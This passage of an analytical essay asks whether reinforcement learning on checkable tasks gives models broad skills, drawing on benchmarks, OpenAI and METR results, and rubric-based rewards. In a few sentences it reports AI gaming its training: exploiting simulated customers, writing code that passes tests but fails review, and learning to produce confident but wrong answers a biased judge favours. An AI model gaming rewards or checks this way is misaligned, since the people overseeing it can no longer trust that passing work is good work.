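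The last of these caveats seems the most important. R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME took at most 0.7 megabytes of feedback. If pretraining has already supplied most of the necessary skills, it takes little information to teach a model which ones to use. The game-playing systems are also a weak precedent, because they started with no knowledge of anything outside their game. A language model that learns to check its arithmetic can already read contracts, so it is at least possible for the habit of checking to carry over to them.

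Patel had made a similar argument about information, but in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay he suggests that learning so little may be an advantage. RL changes only what matters for success, so it is less likely to overwrite the rest of what the model knows. Huan and colleagues' results support him. The internal activity of their RL-trained copy moved less from the base model's than that of the copy trained by imitation (8.5 units against 19.2 on mathematics). RL most changed the probabilities of logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed those of many words unrelated to the task.

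Small changes explain well why RL does little harm to other skills, but they don't show that RL improves those skills. Ord could accept everything Patel says here and still expect depth without breadth, since a model can keep its ability to draft contracts without getting better at it.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel's own doubt is about whether models can get enough practice. He argues that a model must be able to attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, in addition to having its results checked. He calls such tasks "grindable". To teach programming, for example, a company can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents try to add the same feature. Because every copy is identical, differences in the results must come from what the agents did.

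Patel's example of a task that can be checked but not easily repeated is using a computer as a person does, by clicking and typing. It is easy to see whether an agent has ordered the right item, yet progress was slower than in programming. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Companies have to build imitations of popular websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour. Patel mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good images and video in pretraining and the large number of tokens needed to represent a screen.

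Results on OSWorld, a popular benchmark, are roughly what Patel's argument predicts. OSWorld sets tasks in ordinary desktop programs that run on virtual machines, so software can restore the starting point after every attempt. In April 2024 the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% in September 2025, and by early 2026 the best models had caught up with people. Computer use therefore improved fast where the tasks were repeatable. But models also got better at reading screens during that time, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from repetition. Patel expects the problem to go away once AI can build accurate copies of applications.

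Running a business is much harder to repeat. To match one of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, a company would need to open 16 identical copies of each of 32 bakeries, in identical towns, and wait perhaps a year to find out which ones made money, by which time the market would have changed.

A company can simulate a business, but simulated customers behave as their programmers expect, and an agent may learn to exploit them. There have been few attempts with real businesses. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, where it lost money and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Later that year newer models ran the shop with better tools and mostly made a profit. Those models had not had thousands of years of practice at running shops, so the improvement is mildly encouraging evidence that skills learned elsewhere carry over, but the better tools may explain much of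 it.

Patel's argument shows why the laboratories need transfer, but it doesn't show that they won't get it. If practice on programming and mathematics makes a model good at business, nobody has to run a business a thousand times to train it. His evidence against such transfer is weaker. He quotes Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and asks how skills could carry over from office tasks to building a company if they don't even carry over from short tasks to long ones. Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle, which is narrower than how long a project it can manage. Still, the digit puzzles show that the worry about longer problems is reasonable.

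### Tests of judgement

METR's tests from November 2026 included work that is hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on programming and optimisation tasks. They also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes, drawing on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

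Someone who doubts premise 5 would predict results like these. The models had presumably received an enormous amount of RL on checkable problems, and it did not make them good at deciding what is worth measuring. But "useful to METR" is a high standard, and many designs by capable people would probably fail it too. The result would be stronger evidence if people had submitted designs under the same conditions and the researchers had rated them all without knowing who wrote which. It also covers only current models. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, an improvement that could come from transfer, pretraining or direct training.

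Even within a single task, a program's checks can miss things an expert wants. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed human review. Reviewers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a reward based only on test cases still doesn't encourage either quality.

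Epoch AI likewise warns that the faster progress it found may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### OpenAI's figures from its own research

OpenAI has unusually good data on how agents do at real work, because its researchers use them all day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

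OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs a finished model.

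Programming did not come out ahead, even though code either works or doesn't, while monitoring a training run seems to need more judgement. This suggests that a task's complexity can matter more than whether a program could score it. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the tasks may have differed in length and a company's inference software is large and intricate.

The lengths are much shorter at a higher success rate. Naam puts the 80% time horizon extrapolated from METR's chart at 26.7 hours for the start of September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

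An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is hard to reconcile with an intern that can work for days, unless success varies greatly between tasks of the same length. With a constant failure rate, 46% success on three-hour tasks would mean 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam lists himself. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR counts only tasks that it knows, or has good reason to think, people can do, which makes its horizons longer.

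For premise 5, these figures mostly measure transfer between similar kinds of work. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments, which are close to what companies train on. If reliability drops this much between clean and messy tasks in the same field, a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model will do in a hospital or a law firm.

### Rewards for work that no program can check

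The best argument for broad transfer is that RL seems to teach habits that are useful in almost any field, such as checking a result, dividing a problem into parts and giving up on a failed approach. McGrew and Amodei both say they see such gains. In a small controlled example, Huan and colleagues' RL copy did better at programming.

Companies can also extend RL to work that no program can score, so they don't have to rely on transfer alone. One way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. For advice to someone with chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for saying to call an ambulance, 3 for not claiming to know the cause and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted. A response that meets only the first two criteria gets 8 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.8. A rubric with ten criteria can provide up to 10 bits per attempt instead of one, which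 slightly eases the shortage of information that worries Ord.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. On a test of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30% higher than one trained on a judge's single overall mark for each response. The test is also graded with rubrics, written by doctors, so the training resembled the test. The result is therefore good evidence that RL can improve a model's work on tasks without a single right answer, but weaker evidence that patients would get better advice.

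A model can also be trained to grade work that a program can't check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to match experts' grades of proofs written in ordinary language, and used its grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. A further model checked whether the faults the grader reported were real. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs are still a favourable case for this method, because experts nearly always agree on whether one is right.

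The judge's mistakes limit what RL can achieve on work that can't be checked automatically. Random mistakes do little harm. If a judge accepts 80% of good essays and 40% of bad ones, good essays still get more reward on average, and with enough attempts the model will learn to write them. But if the judge consistently favors a particular flaw, such as by accepting 90% of essays that are confident but wrong, RL will teach the model to write those. METR's philosophy test therefore matters outside philosophy too, because a model that grades arguments worse than people do is a poor judge to use in training.

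A model's skill at judging open-ended work may depend on transfer from checkable problems. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had Kimi K2 (2025) use rubrics to compare its own answers to open-ended requests, and kept training the judge on problems with checkable answers to keep its judgement sound. This works only if learning to judge mathematics and code better also makes a model better at judging essays, which is premise 5 applied to judging.

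If rubrics and trained judges work well enough, premise 5 could be false and RL could still produce AGI, because companies would train models directly on nearly every field. That would cost far more than relying on transfer, since experts would have to write or approve criteria for each field. It would also leave out tasks where even experts can't tell for years whether a decision was right.

### Results that would show broad transfer

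Good results from today's models in law or management can't settle the question, because nobody outside the companies that trained them knows how much of either subject the training included. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a strong model, one with RL only on mathematics, code and other problems that a program can check, and the other with the same amount of RL but random rewards, to account for improvements that any RL would bring. Experts would then grade both copies' work in fields that neither had practised, such as legal advice or the design of experiments, without knowing which copy had produced it. Someone other than the developers should choose the fields, preferably after the training has finished.

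One large gain in the untrained fields would not show that transfer is as broad as the laboratories need, because they are betting that gains will continue as they add thousands of environments. Transfer would be that broad if work in those fields kept improving as the number of environments rose from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000. If the gains levelled off while scores on the training problems kept rising, Ord would be right that the training produces depth without breadth.

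Whether RL on short tasks improves performance on long ones needs a separate test. A company could use RL only on tasks that take people less than an hour, then compare how often the model and a copy without that training complete projects that take people a week. The experiment with digit puzzles suggests also recording the model's methods, because a model that abandons a good method on long projects needs different training from one that never learned it.
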